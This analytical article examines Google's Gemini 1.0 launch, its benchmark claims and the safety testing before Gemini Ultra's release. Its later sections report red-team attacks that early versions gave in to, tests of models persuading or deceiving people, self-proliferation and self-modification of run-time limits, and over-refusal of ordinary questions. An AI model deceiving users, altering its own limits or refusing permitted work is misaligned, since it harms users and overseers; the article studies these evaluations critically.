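# Google's Gemini 1.0 Launch of December 2023 and the Later Release of Gemini Ultra

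## What Google announced, what it released, and how to read the scores

Google announced Gemini 1.0, a family of three large language models, on 6 December 2023. Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write answers to what users type. The largest of the three is Gemini Ultra, the middle one is Gemini Pro and the smallest is Gemini Nano. Google began releasing Pro and Nano the day it announced them and released Ultra in February 2024.

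The launch came a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and made chatbots a mass product. Google had done much of the early research behind such systems, but it didn't release its own chatbot, Bard, until 2023. Gordon Fletcher, in the University of Salford's *Expert Comment* (2023), described Gemini as a challenge to twelve months of ChatGPT dominance. Google had already merged DeepMind, its London-based laboratory, with the Brain team of Google Research in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis. Hassabis told staff that the work now called for greater speed and simpler decision-making (Google DeepMind, 2023). Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, reported the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model Google compared Gemini with in most of the comparisons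 it published in December.

Those comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Google also stressed that Gemini was multimodal, meaning it could work with images, audio and video as well as text. After the main training run, developers fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm.

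### What people could use in December 2023

The launch post, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), announced that Bard would run on a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro from 6 December, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Most of Europe was not among them. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) promised a European release in the near future, and The Independent's *Google rolls out upgrade to AI chatbot Bard across UK* reported the British release later that month. Bard with Gemini Pro accepted only text prompts, so the product most people could try lacked the multimodal features presented at launch.

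Google put Nano in one phone, the Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. Developers got access to Pro on 13 December. *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Banks and Gokturk, 2023) describes a model that took text and returned text, and a separate version, Gemini Pro Vision, that also accepted images. Both were free up to 60 requests a minute.

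Google gave no release date for Ultra more specific than "early next year". Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would have access first, while Google finished its safety checks and further training. The public would then be able to use the model in Bard Advanced, a new version of Google's chatbot.

The announcement led with Ultra's scores, but anyone who opened Bard that week to see the model that "beat human experts" was using a weaker one. In *Google unveils Gemini*, Platformer's launch-day interview and report, Casey Newton wrote that he had used none of the models and could hardly compare them with rivals. He guessed, sensibly, that Pro was Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model behind the free ChatGPT, and that Ultra would compete with OpenAI's best.

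### Thirty out of 32

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Ultra exceeded the best published results on 30 of 32 widely used academic benchmarks. Google published the evidence the same day in a technical report, *Gemini*. Longer versions followed, so "the first report" here means the one of 6 December 2023. These scores are now historical, because models have since gone from answering exam questions to working as agents on long tasks. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* traces how testing changed with them, from short prompts to agentic sandboxes.

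Google broke the 30 wins down into 10 of 12 text benchmarks, 9 of 9 for images, 6 of 6 for video and 5 of 5 for speech. On two of the image tests, however, the tables in the first report list higher scores for an older Google model, PaLI-X. It scored 81.4% against Ultra's 79.5% on AI2D (science diagrams) and 86.1% against 77.8% on VQAv2 (questions about photographs). Google had fine-tuned PaLI-X for those particular tests, and it noted that such models were not directly comparable with an untuned Ultra. That is fair, but Ultra leads on all nine image benchmarks only if fine-tuned models are excluded. The summary also credits all five speech wins to Ultra, although the audio section describes tests of Pro and Nano.

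Many of Ultra's wins over GPT-4 were also small. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ultra scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Ultra scored 83.6% and GPT-4 scored 83.1%. Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, concluded from Google's figures that Ultra would be only an incremental improvement on GPT-4.

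### The claim about human experts

Google's boldest claim in the launch post was that Ultra, with a score of 90.0%, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. MMLU (massive multitask language understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. The expert level is 89.8%, so Ultra's exact score of 90.04% was about a quarter of a percentage point higher.

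The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, not the result of a group of experts taking the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, averaged the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions, and used "an educated guess" where it had no such data. Untrained people recruited online scored 34.5%. DeepMind researchers had described the expert figure as an estimate in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), two years before the launch. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked 100 questions in each subject and found wrong answer keys and questions that lacked necessary context. Ultra's result supports the claim that it did very well on MMLU, but a margin of 0.24 points over an estimate, on an exam with some wrong answers in the key, can't support a claim about human experts.

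Google got Ultra to 90% with its own procedure, "uncertainty-routed chain of thought". A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. For each question, the model writes 32 chains, each ending in one of the four options. A program then takes the most common answer if agreement on it passes a threshold. Otherwise, the program discards all 32 chains and takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without any written reasoning.

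Suppose the threshold were 20 out of 32. If 26 chains end in B, the answer is B. If the chains split 11, 9, 8 and 4, the model's direct answer is used instead. Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using a set of validation questions.

The first report and its appendix hold enough numbers to compare Ultra with GPT-4 in four ways:

| How the model's answer was chosen | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
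|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 chains, no threshold | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Majority of 32 chains, with threshold | 90.04% | 87.29% |

Ultra leads in the last row only. For GPT-4 the threshold added nothing, since a simple vote had already brought the whole gain. For Ultra it added five points. The arithmetic behind that jump is worth a moment. If f is the share of questions on which the chains disagree too much, then

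gain over simple voting = f × (accuracy of direct answers − accuracy of the vote, both on those questions)

If a quarter of the questions were disputed, the direct answer would have to score 20 points higher than the vote on those questions to raise the overall score by five points. So Ultra's written reasoning must have led to wrong answers fairly often on hard questions, and the threshold compensated by switching to the direct answer. The appendix gives neither the share of disputed questions nor the threshold, so readers could not check how the method produced the gain.

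The last row shows that Ultra could get more MMLU questions right than GPT-4 when each model was run dozens of times per question and its answers were combined using Google's method. This is real evidence of what Ultra could achieve with that method. The first row shows GPT-4 ahead by 2.7 points under the usual way of reporting MMLU, which is much closer to what a person gets from asking once. Even that lead is uncertain, because the 86.4% is OpenAI's own figure and the second row is close to a tie.

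Google's blog post compared Ultra's 90% in the last row with GPT-4's 86.4% in the first. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, wrote that this "was not a controlled comparison". The technical report already included GPT-4's score with the same prompting method as Ultra's 90%, which was 87.29%. Using that score, Ultra would still have led, by 2.75 points instead of 3.6.

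Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, responded later in December with *Steering at the Frontier*, which reported a GPT-4 score of 90.10%, 0.06 points higher than Ultra's. Microsoft's researchers had added a simpler prompting method to one they had developed for medical questions, and combined the two based on GPT-4's confidence in each answer. OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide the confidence scores this required, so ordinary users could not have repeated the test that month. In Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, Nathan Lambert objected that Microsoft had not tested Ultra with the same method. By then, the companies were comparing prompting methods at least as much as models.

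### HellaSwag and the effect of training data

Ultra trailed GPT-4 most clearly on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Ultra's score was only one percentage point above the 86.8% of Google's older model, PaLM 2.

To find out why, Google's researchers trained Ultra and Pro for another hundred steps, a tiny amount, on extracts from the websites that HellaSwag's training questions came from. Gemini's main training had not included those extracts. According to the first report, Ultra's score rose to 96.0% and Pro's to 89.6%, this time with one worked example in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the same test.

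The extracts matched the benchmark's training questions, but the scores come from separate validation questions, so Ultra need not have memorised any answers. Familiarity with the same kind of text may have been enough to raise its score. The change from ten examples to one makes the before-and-after comparison slightly less exact, but hardly enough to explain eight points. A gap of this size on HellaSwag can therefore come from differences in training data without any difference in common sense, though this doesn't show that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on such text.

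The same doubt applies to the tests that Ultra won. Google dropped one benchmark, LAMBADA, after finding leaked data, and pointed readers to newer or unpublished tests as a cleaner measure. Ultra led GPT-4 only slightly on those tests. It scored 74.9% against GPT-4's 73.9% on Natural2Code, a private set of programming tasks. It solved 32% of 150 recent questions from American mathematics competitions, against 30% for GPT-4, a difference of three questions.

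### What outsiders found when they tested Pro

In December, only a group Google had chosen could run Ultra, but anyone could test Pro. Google's claim for Pro was modest, with Hsiao writing that it had beaten GPT-3.5 on six of eight benchmarks. TechCrunch remarked that beating a model more than a year old looked more like catching up. One of the six wins came from an uneven comparison. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google reported 86.5% for Pro by majority vote over 32 attempts, against 57.1% for GPT-3.5 with five worked examples and no vote.

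Within two weeks, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and BerriAI had tested the claim. They sent the same prompts to Gemini Pro, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The tasks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, translation and the use of websites. AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), a repost of a VentureBeat article, reports MMLU scores of 64.12% for Pro, 67.75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.48% for GPT-4 Turbo. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, Pro fell to 60.63% and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 70.07%. On most of the other tasks, Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did better on problems that needed very long answers, and in translation it beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in 8 of 20 languages.

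Two of the team's observations help explain the low scores. Pro chose option D far too often, whatever the question, and it refused some questions on safety grounds. The researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. This is defensible, since a refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it means the scores reflect both the model's knowledge and how strictly Google had set its filters.

The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* compared these results with Google's own. Google reported 71.8% on MMLU with five examples and 75.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the study found 64.1% and 65.6%. Google's reply, which AIPressRoom prints in full, repeated the technical report's table and quoted its passage on leaked data, but did not explain the gap.

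In May 2024, Mai and Liang, who work on HELM, Stanford University's open testing framework, published a better-controlled check. They ran the whole MMLU test with the same five examples per subject for every model and published every prompt and answer. Pro scored 70.0%, only 1.8 points below Google's number, and GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's. So Google had not inflated Pro's MMLU score by much, and the Carnegie Mellon figure was probably low because of prompts, filters or both. But Google's claimed lead over GPT-3.5 on this test was also only 1.8 points (71.8% against 70%), small enough that a different prompt could erase it. The table of 25 models does not include Ultra, which had been on sale for three months.

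## What the safety claims said and what the reports show

In the section of Google's launch post headed "Built with responsibility and safety at the core", Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date", covering bias and toxicity. They said Google had done new research on cyber-offense, persuasion and autonomy, and was using the Real Toxicity Prompts benchmark to find problems during training. They also said classifiers and filters would limit harmful content.

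The first *Gemini* report has about four pages on safety. They explain how Google organised the work but contain no safety results for Ultra, so readers in December had to take most of the launch post's safety section on trust. In a footnote, Google promised more detail before Ultra's general release. The revised *Gemini* report contains that detail. It dates from 8 February 2024 or later, since it calls Bard by its new name, Gemini.

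### The order of the work

Google began with impact assessments, in which staff set out the harms and benefits they expected from the models. The first report lists factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks and fair representation as areas of focus. According to the revised report, one team at Google DeepMind assessed the models, and another at Google assessed the products built on them, such as Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot first announced as Bard Advanced. Assessors also considered whether people could use the models' ability to process images and video for surveillance.

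Google's safety policies define what the models should not produce, including hate speech, harassment, sexual content involving children and guidance on making weapons. Google used the same categories to judge whether a model was ready to launch.

Google then ran two kinds of test. In development evaluations, the team tested the model, changed the training, tested again and kept the changes that helped. Assurance evaluations were for governance and review. A group outside the development team ran them, usually after a training run or another milestone, on prompts held out from training. The developers received only general lessons from the results.

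Holding test data back from training matters because developers can improve a test score without improving the model much. Suppose they have 1,000 harmful prompts and the model answers 100 of them badly. They train it on good answers to those 100, and the failure rate drops from 10% to almost nothing. On 1,000 new prompts it might still be 7%, because the model has learned more about particular prompts than about the policy. The 7% is the better guide to what users will see. If the developers trained on the new prompts too, the failure rate on those prompts would also stop being a useful guide.

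Google's held-out data had a weakness, though. For the text tests, a language model wrote adversarial prompts from examples that human testers had collected and checked. Google filtered and rewrote the prompts, then split them into development and assurance sets, which contained different prompts of the same kind. An assurance test could therefore show that the safety training worked on unseen prompts, but it was much less likely to expose a type of attack missing from the original examples.

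After the tests, Google changed the training and tested again. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal review body, gave feedback throughout and set targets in key policy areas such as child safety. Neither report gives the targets or the models' scores against them. Apart from the outside groups that tested Ultra, everyone who judged the models in this process worked for Google.

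### How Google trained the models to avoid harmful answers

The first report describes safety training in some detail. Google's staff listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. For each type, they collected requests likely to draw a harmful answer. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of these, and language models generated others from keywords. The team then gave the requests to Gemini and looked for areas where it did badly.

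To correct problems in those areas, the team needed many examples of good answers. It produced most of them with a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic. Google gave a language model a passage of its content policy, and the model revised draft answers to fit the passage and chose between several candidates. For sensitive subjects such as elections, Google used the policy text to encourage the model not to take sides. Google then fine-tuned Gemini on the results.

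RLHF followed. Google trained a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and combined its separate scores into one:

total reward = a × helpfulness + b × factuality + c × safety

The weights determine how readily the model refuses. Suppose a full answer to a clearly harmful request scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 0 and 1. If the two are equally factual, the refusal scores higher overall whenever the safety weight, c, is larger than the helpfulness weight, a. If the request is borderline and a full answer scores 0.7 for safety, the refusal gains only 0.3 on safety, so it scores higher overall only if 0.3 × c is larger than a. With c at twice a, the model refuses the harmful request and answers the borderline one. With c at four times a, it refuses both. Google did not publish its weights, so readers could not tell how it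 had balanced helpfulness against safety.

In one example from the revised report, a user asked for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote the page. Its successor, running on Gemini Pro, called the request ethically questionable, recommended reliable scientific sources and suggested clear disclaimers if the page was satire. Google labelled the second answer "safer and more helpful". That answer is more accurate, but it doesn't give the user the page, and calling it more helpful assumes Google's view of what the user ought to want.

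According to the first report, the training dealt with "a majority" of the text harms identified in Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. "A majority" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The report has no comparable statement for Ultra.

Unlike the December version, the revised report includes the finding that safety training on text alone was ineffective when a harmful request combined text with an image, so Google had to build separate training data for such requests. The launch post had promised new protections for Gemini's multimodal abilities, and this finding is the best evidence that the models needed them.

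### The December figures were about accuracy, and about Pro

The mitigation part of the first report does contain a table of results. It compares two versions of Gemini Pro, one with training aimed at factual accuracy and one without:

| What Google measured | Pro without the training | Pro with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing factual errors | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Faithfulness to sources in the prompt | 40.2% | 59.7% |
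| Correct hedging on unanswerable questions | 0% | 69.3% |

Human raters checked each answer for the first two rows, and an automatic test produced the third. "Hedging" here means responding that a question has no answer, for example because it rests on a false premise. The models had no search tool.

These are real improvements, and the gains in the first two rows are much larger than their margins of error, but after the training Pro still failed to hedge correctly on about three in ten unanswerable questions. The 3.4% error rate applies to Google's own set of questions and may not hold for the questions Bard's users asked. The table supports the launch post's description of factuality as a problem Google was still working on. It isn't evidence for any claim about hate speech, weapons, hacking or Ultra.

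### Content safety, with and without filters

The revised report describes tests of whether the models broke Google's content policies. For text, Google used adversarial prompts in 12 languages, and a mix of automatic classifiers and human raters judged the answers. Google ran these tests without the safety filters used in the finished products, which is the right way to test the model itself.

In text, Google found that policy violations had fallen over time and that Ultra and Pro had "similar safety profiles". Medical advice and harassment needed the most improvement. In early image tests, the models could write captions that broke the policies, and Google reported "notable improvements" after further work. More than 1,000 employees from 39 countries and regions helped assemble the test prompts for video. Hateful and dangerous content were the weak areas for video, partly because the models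 described things that the video did not show.

Google gave no violation rate for any of these findings. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% would both count as improvement, but they would mean very different things for users. The finding that Ultra resembled Pro is more useful because anyone could test Pro, but it shows only that Ultra was about as safe as a model whose violation rate Google had not published.

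The launch post's claim about classifiers and filters was the hardest for readers to check. The first report covers the filtering of training data but not filters around the finished models. The revised report confirms that Gemini Advanced had such filters and that Google's cloud customers got them by default, but it doesn't state how much harmful content the filters caught or how many harmless answers they blocked. Outsiders could see some harmless answers being blocked in December, when Pro refused some of the Carnegie Mellon team's ordinary test questions.

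### Bias and toxicity

Pichai and Hassabis described Real Toxicity Prompts as 100,000 prompts of varying toxicity, collected from the web by experts at the Allen Institute for AI. They promised details soon. The first report's safety section has no result from the test, but the revised report has one. During the main training run, before any safety training, Google had the model continue 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. The average score stayed around 6%.

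The 6% figure is an average toxicity score, not the share of continuations that were toxic. The average would be 6% if 6 continuations in 100 scored 100% and the rest scored zero, or if every continuation scored a harmless 6%, and readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. The test is also narrower than the launch post suggested, because it measures whether an unfinished model produces toxic text without provocation. Google had written that it was using such benchmarks to make sure Gemini's output followed its policies, but this result can't establish that for a finished chatbot facing hostile users.

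Google tested for bias in text with three existing benchmarks that check whether a model's answers reinforce harmful stereotypes. On one, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), scores run from −1, where every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every answer follows it. Gemini's average was close to zero. Here too, an average can hide differences between groups, since scores of 0.3 for one group and −0.3 for another average to zero.

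Google noted that accuracy on most of these tests quickly approached 99%, and suggested that more capable models may be less prone to such harms. That may be true, but tests that nearly every strong model passes are also no longer very useful. Google acknowledged this and called for new measures that go beyond common stereotypes and two genders.

In its image tests, Google found no large differences in the quality of captions for people of different skin tones and gender appearances, though it warned that the human-written captions used for comparison could themselves be biased. The models did worse on photographs from poorer regions and from places outside North America and Europe. When asked, they also guessed at things a picture can't show, such as a person's level of education, but Google saw no consistent pattern of more guesses about one group than another.

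### Dangerous capabilities

The claim about cyber-offense, persuasion and autonomy concerns a different kind of test, the dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do something that could enable large-scale harm, whether or not it usually would. The idea in both Gemini reports comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane and colleagues. The paper lists such abilities, including finding and exploiting security flaws, shaping people's beliefs, building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", in which a model breaks out of the environment it runs in.

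In December, Google documented its ongoing tests for biohazards, persuasion and cybersecurity in a single sentence, without mentioning autonomy or giving the tests' designs or results. The revised report summarizes five sets of tests.

Google tested the hacking ability of Pro, Ultra and Gemini Advanced by giving them access to a command line and setting them capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Ultra and Gemini Advanced solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled when a challenge needed longer exploration and planning. Google also asked the models to identify security flaws and security-related fixes in source code, and their accuracy on both tasks was "notably low".

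Pro or Ultra tried to persuade or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversations. The models sometimes succeeded, and Google called the overall results mixed. Even some success is worth knowing about in a product meant for millions of people, but a study of single conversations can't measure the effects at that scale. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that model evaluations reveal less about risks that depend on wider social and political forces.

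Google tested Pro and Ultra for self-proliferation by using them to build autonomous agents, which are programs that let a model take a series of actions by itself. It gave the agents difficult tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves. The agents were not close to succeeding on most of the tasks, and Google did not name the exceptions in its summary.

Google tested the models for situational awareness, meaning whether they could reason about the computer systems around them and change those systems when they had an incentive to. For example, a model might score better on a task if it edited the program that limits its running time. Without hints, Pro and Ultra generally failed to notice such opportunities. The summary omits their results with hints, which would help show whether they were unable to make such changes or just didn't look for opportunities to.

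**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each of the biological, radiological and nuclear areas. Experts judged how accurate the answers were and how useful they would be to a non-expert. Google also used multiple-choice questions in these three areas. For chemical hazards, it used more than 360 closed-ended questions and no human raters. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

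The expert ratings come closest to testing the main concern, whether a model would help someone without training. But 50 questions are too few to rule out a rare failure. Even if the experts had found no dangerous answers, the true rate on such questions could still be as high as 6%, because a model with that rate would get through 50 questions without a dangerous answer about one time in 20. The chemical test measures knowledge, which is a weaker guide to how much the model would help.

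All five summaries suggest that Gemini 1.0 had limited dangerous abilities. But they omit the number of hacking challenges, the number of participants and all success rates, so readers can't judge from the revised report alone how limited the abilities were. Google promised more detail in a separate paper, and Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in March 2024. The summaries also omit any threshold, a level fixed in advance at which a result would count as alarming. Google later adopted such thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", and applied them in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. It defines them by the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

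Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described Argon's successor as state-of-the-art in cybersecurity and long tasks. On AI systems that build better AI, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that some parts of the research are becoming automated, but humans remain involved and the research as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

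### What stayed undisclosed

The broadest claim in the launch post was that Gemini had more comprehensive safety evaluations than any earlier Google model. Neither Gemini report lists the tests Google ran on each earlier model, so readers can't use them to check the claim, but the range of tests in the revised report makes it plausible. Even if it's true, it only describes how much Google tested Gemini, and a model can be tested comprehensively and still do badly.

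Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about a model. For the May 2024 edition, Stanford CRFM (2024) asked 19 companies to submit reports on their own models, and 14 agreed. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4 scored lower on transparency than competing models, according to Asia Business Daily's *‘GPT-4·Gemini Ultra’ AI Transparency Ranks Low*. The Index measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a model is unsafe.

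The Index is relevant to whether Google could have published more. For 96 of its 100 indicators, at least one developer had disclosed the required information, so very little of it is impossible to disclose, although a company may have commercial or security reasons to withhold some. Google gave the size of the two Nano models, 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not the size of Pro or Ultra. It described the training data only by broad type, such as web documents, books and code. Security might justify withholding the questions about weapons, but it hardly explains why Google left out how often Ultra gave bad medical advice.

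## Why Gemini Ultra came later and what was tested first

Pichai and Hassabis wrote in the launch post that Google was holding back Ultra while it completed "extensive trust and safety checks", including red teaming by outside parties, and further refined the model with fine-tuning and RLHF. Newton, writing in Platformer, gave only the trust and safety testing as the reason for the delay.

The RLHF Google used to refine Ultra rewarded helpfulness and factual accuracy as well as safety. A company that only wanted a better chatbot would do much of the same training, so the launch post doesn't show that safety alone determined Ultra's release date.

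When Newton asked whether Gemini would have abilities that earlier models lacked, Hassabis said Google was testing Ultra partly to find out. He told Platformer that Google was "kind of in beta", testing the model for safety and responsibility "but also to see how else it can be fine-tuned".

### An earlier postponement

Google told some customers to expect a delay before it explained it publicly. UC Today's *Google Delays Launch of GPT-4 Rival Gemini* (2023), published on 17 November, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Google had planned to release Gemini by December but was now telling some cloud customers and partners not to expect it until the first quarter of 2024. The Information's sources said Google was delaying because it wasn't sure Gemini could match GPT-4 and wanted the model in its own consumer products before outside developers got it. Staff also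 still worried about a factual error Bard had made in a demonstration earlier that year.

This is a second-hand account of what unnamed people said, and it concerns Gemini as a whole, part of which did come out in December. But it fits Ultra's release, which came in the first quarter of 2024 and reached Google's chatbot subscribers before developers. The doubt about GPT-4 is also believable, because many of Ultra's leads in Google's published scores were narrow. The earlier postponement weakens the safety explanation but doesn't refute it, since Google may have allowed time for safety checks when it chose the new date.

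Competition may explain why Google announced Ultra in December, two months before anyone could buy it. A commenter on *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Google had released a model inferior to GPT-4 and an "I.O.U" for a better one. The early announcement let Google publish a comparison with GPT-4 before the end of the year, but that motive doesn't explain the wait.

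The best evidence for the safety explanation is the amount of testing Google did during those two months. Its own red teams and outside groups worked on a version of Ultra from December 2023, and Google DeepMind ran the dangerous-capability evaluations it later published in January 2024. Safety checks, quality and product plans probably all affected the date, but Google has published no test result that changed it.

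### Google's own red teams

Google did the red teaming on a December 2023 checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved at one point in its development. The revised report, *Gemini*, describes two methods.

In one kind of test, Google's staff and outside experts simulated attackers. They decided who each attacker was, what that person could do and what they wanted, then played the part. The least skilled was a determined amateur with several hours to spend and no advanced knowledge of coding or prompting. The most skilled could fine-tune the model and design attacks for a particular target. An attack succeeded if it disrupted the service, made the model act in ways its developers had not intended, or exposed private information such as training data.

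The simulations showed that early versions of the model gave in to simple attacks and went along with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. An amateur could have carried out such attacks, which is a good reason to test before release. Google wrote that finding these weaknesses allowed it to mitigate them in later models. But it didn't give the attacks' success rate before or after the fix, identify the early versions, or report repeating the attacks on the model it released.

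Google's other method was structured red teaming, in which testers examined whether breaches of the safety policies affected some demographic groups more than others. They drew on medical expertise, fact-checking and people's lived experience, and compared mild attempts to provoke a bad answer with aggressive ones. Even the mild attempts exposed weaknesses across the policy areas, and the aggressive ones succeeded more often. The mild failures may matter more for a consumer product, because ordinary users can run into them unintentionally. Google wrote that it was continuing to develop fixes, which suggests that it had not solved all of these problems when it published the results.

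### What the outside testers could and couldn't do

Google began working with "a small set" of independent groups in 2023 and gave them a December checkpoint of Ultra as well. It chose groups with expertise in areas that governments had singled out in three documents from that year:

- the White House commitments, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to the US government
- the US executive order on AI
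- the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries agreed that AI "poses significant risks", as Hogarth (2024) recalls in *AI Safety Institute*

The areas tested included autonomous replication (whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help), hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The groups also looked at societal risks, such as bias and false information.

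Google advised each outside group on the scope of its tests and made experts available, but the groups designed their methods, wrote their prompts and reported their results independently. This made up for the weakness of Google's own held-out prompts, because outside groups could try things nobody at Google had thought of.

The groups had access for "a number of weeks", through a chat window or a programming interface that let them send prompts in batches. That is long enough to try a great many prompts, but much tighter for testing autonomous replication, because the testers may first have to build an autonomous agent. The hours that groups work in that time can also vary widely. When Google arranged similar tests of its next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, some groups worked full time and others spent one to three days a week.

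The testers had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read answers but not examine the model itself. Google didn't give them Ultra's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the version from before fine-tuning, or a way to search the training data. If Ultra declined to answer a question about a pathogen, the refusal alone didn't show whether it lacked the information or had been trained to withhold it. Training the refusals away could have helped settle this, but that required the weights, so the testers could only try rewording the question.

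Black-box testing is still a realistic way to assess misuse by customers, who don't get the weights either, but it is a poor way to assess what someone could do after stealing the model.

Google also kept training Ultra after December. Further training may have fixed faults that the testers found, but it can also damage protections that worked before. Google did not report that the groups tested the model again once it was finished.

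**Safety filters.** Groups that used the programming interface could turn some of the filters down or off, but Google wanted most of the external testing done with filters on. Its reason was that the tests should reflect what users would experience. This is a sound reason. People use the model and its filters together, and only a test of the two together can show that the filters miss harmful answers in one language or block harmless ones in another. The drawback is that the testers see a combined result:

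harmful answers seen = harmful answers written by the model × share the filters miss

If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of hostile prompts and the filters miss 5% of those answers, testers see harmful answers to 1% of prompts. They would also see 1% if the model gave harmful answers to only 2% of prompts and the filters missed half. But an attacker who got round the filters would get harmful answers from the first model ten times as often as from the second. Violation rates from Google's own unfiltered tests would help show which case was closer to Ultra's, but Google didn't publish them.

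**Choice of testers.** Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) examined six developers, including Google, through desk research and interviews with researchers. It found that developers act as gatekeepers and can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. For Ultra, Google chose the groups, advised them on scope and received their reports. The list of areas tested includes several awkward subjects, and there is no sign that Google steered anyone away from one. But the revised report doesn't name the groups or give their findings, so readers can't ask a tester whether Google's account is complete. Google did discuss some outside results in its report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it evidently didn't consider all such findings too sensitive to publish.

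### The British government's access

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to test advanced AI, was likely one of the outside testers. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short Verge item of 7 February 2024, cited a Financial Times report that the institute had access to unreleased models such as Gemini Ultra. On 5 February its chair, Hogarth, had announced that it had started testing leading companies' models before release, though he named none of them. The institute then had 23 technical researchers, and its work covered chemical and biological misuse, hacking, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards.

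According to the same Verge item, Google and other companies were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model the institute considered risky, so the institute could have given Google a reason to wait but could not have made it do so.

### Testing the finished chatbot

Google also tested Gemini Advanced, with its filters and other features in place. The revised report gives more numbers for this work than for any of the red teaming of Ultra itself:

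| Who tested Gemini Advanced | Scale |
|---|---|
| Trained testers on Google's staff | 164 people in 24 countries, more than 1,400 queries or conversations |
| Google staff trying it out | tens of thousands of people and 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours |
| "Priority" users from outside | 120 people |
| "Power users" recruited by a contractor | 50 people |
| Outside security testers | number not given |

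The 164 trained testers submitted an average of between eight and nine queries or conversations each, which covered a broad range of countries and subjects but were too few for sustained adversarial testing. The staff trial was far larger, though it produced only about 190 survey responses and 11 research interviews. Google also collected more than 100,000 ratings in its safety evaluations of the product.

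Much of this testing checked the chatbot's quality as well as its safety. The 120 priority users, who included influencers and what Google called thought leaders, commented on coding, accuracy and the chatbot's personality. Google also tested its tone in separate rounds. The outside security testers tried to get past the chatbot's protections and looked for security faults in its interface.

### The release on 8 February

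Google released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, 64 days after announcing it. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced that Gemini Advanced was available in English in more than 150 countries and territories for $19.99 a month, after a free two-month trial. The same day, Google renamed Bard and began releasing a mobile app. A coordinated launch like this takes preparation, which is another reason to doubt that safety testing alone determined the date.

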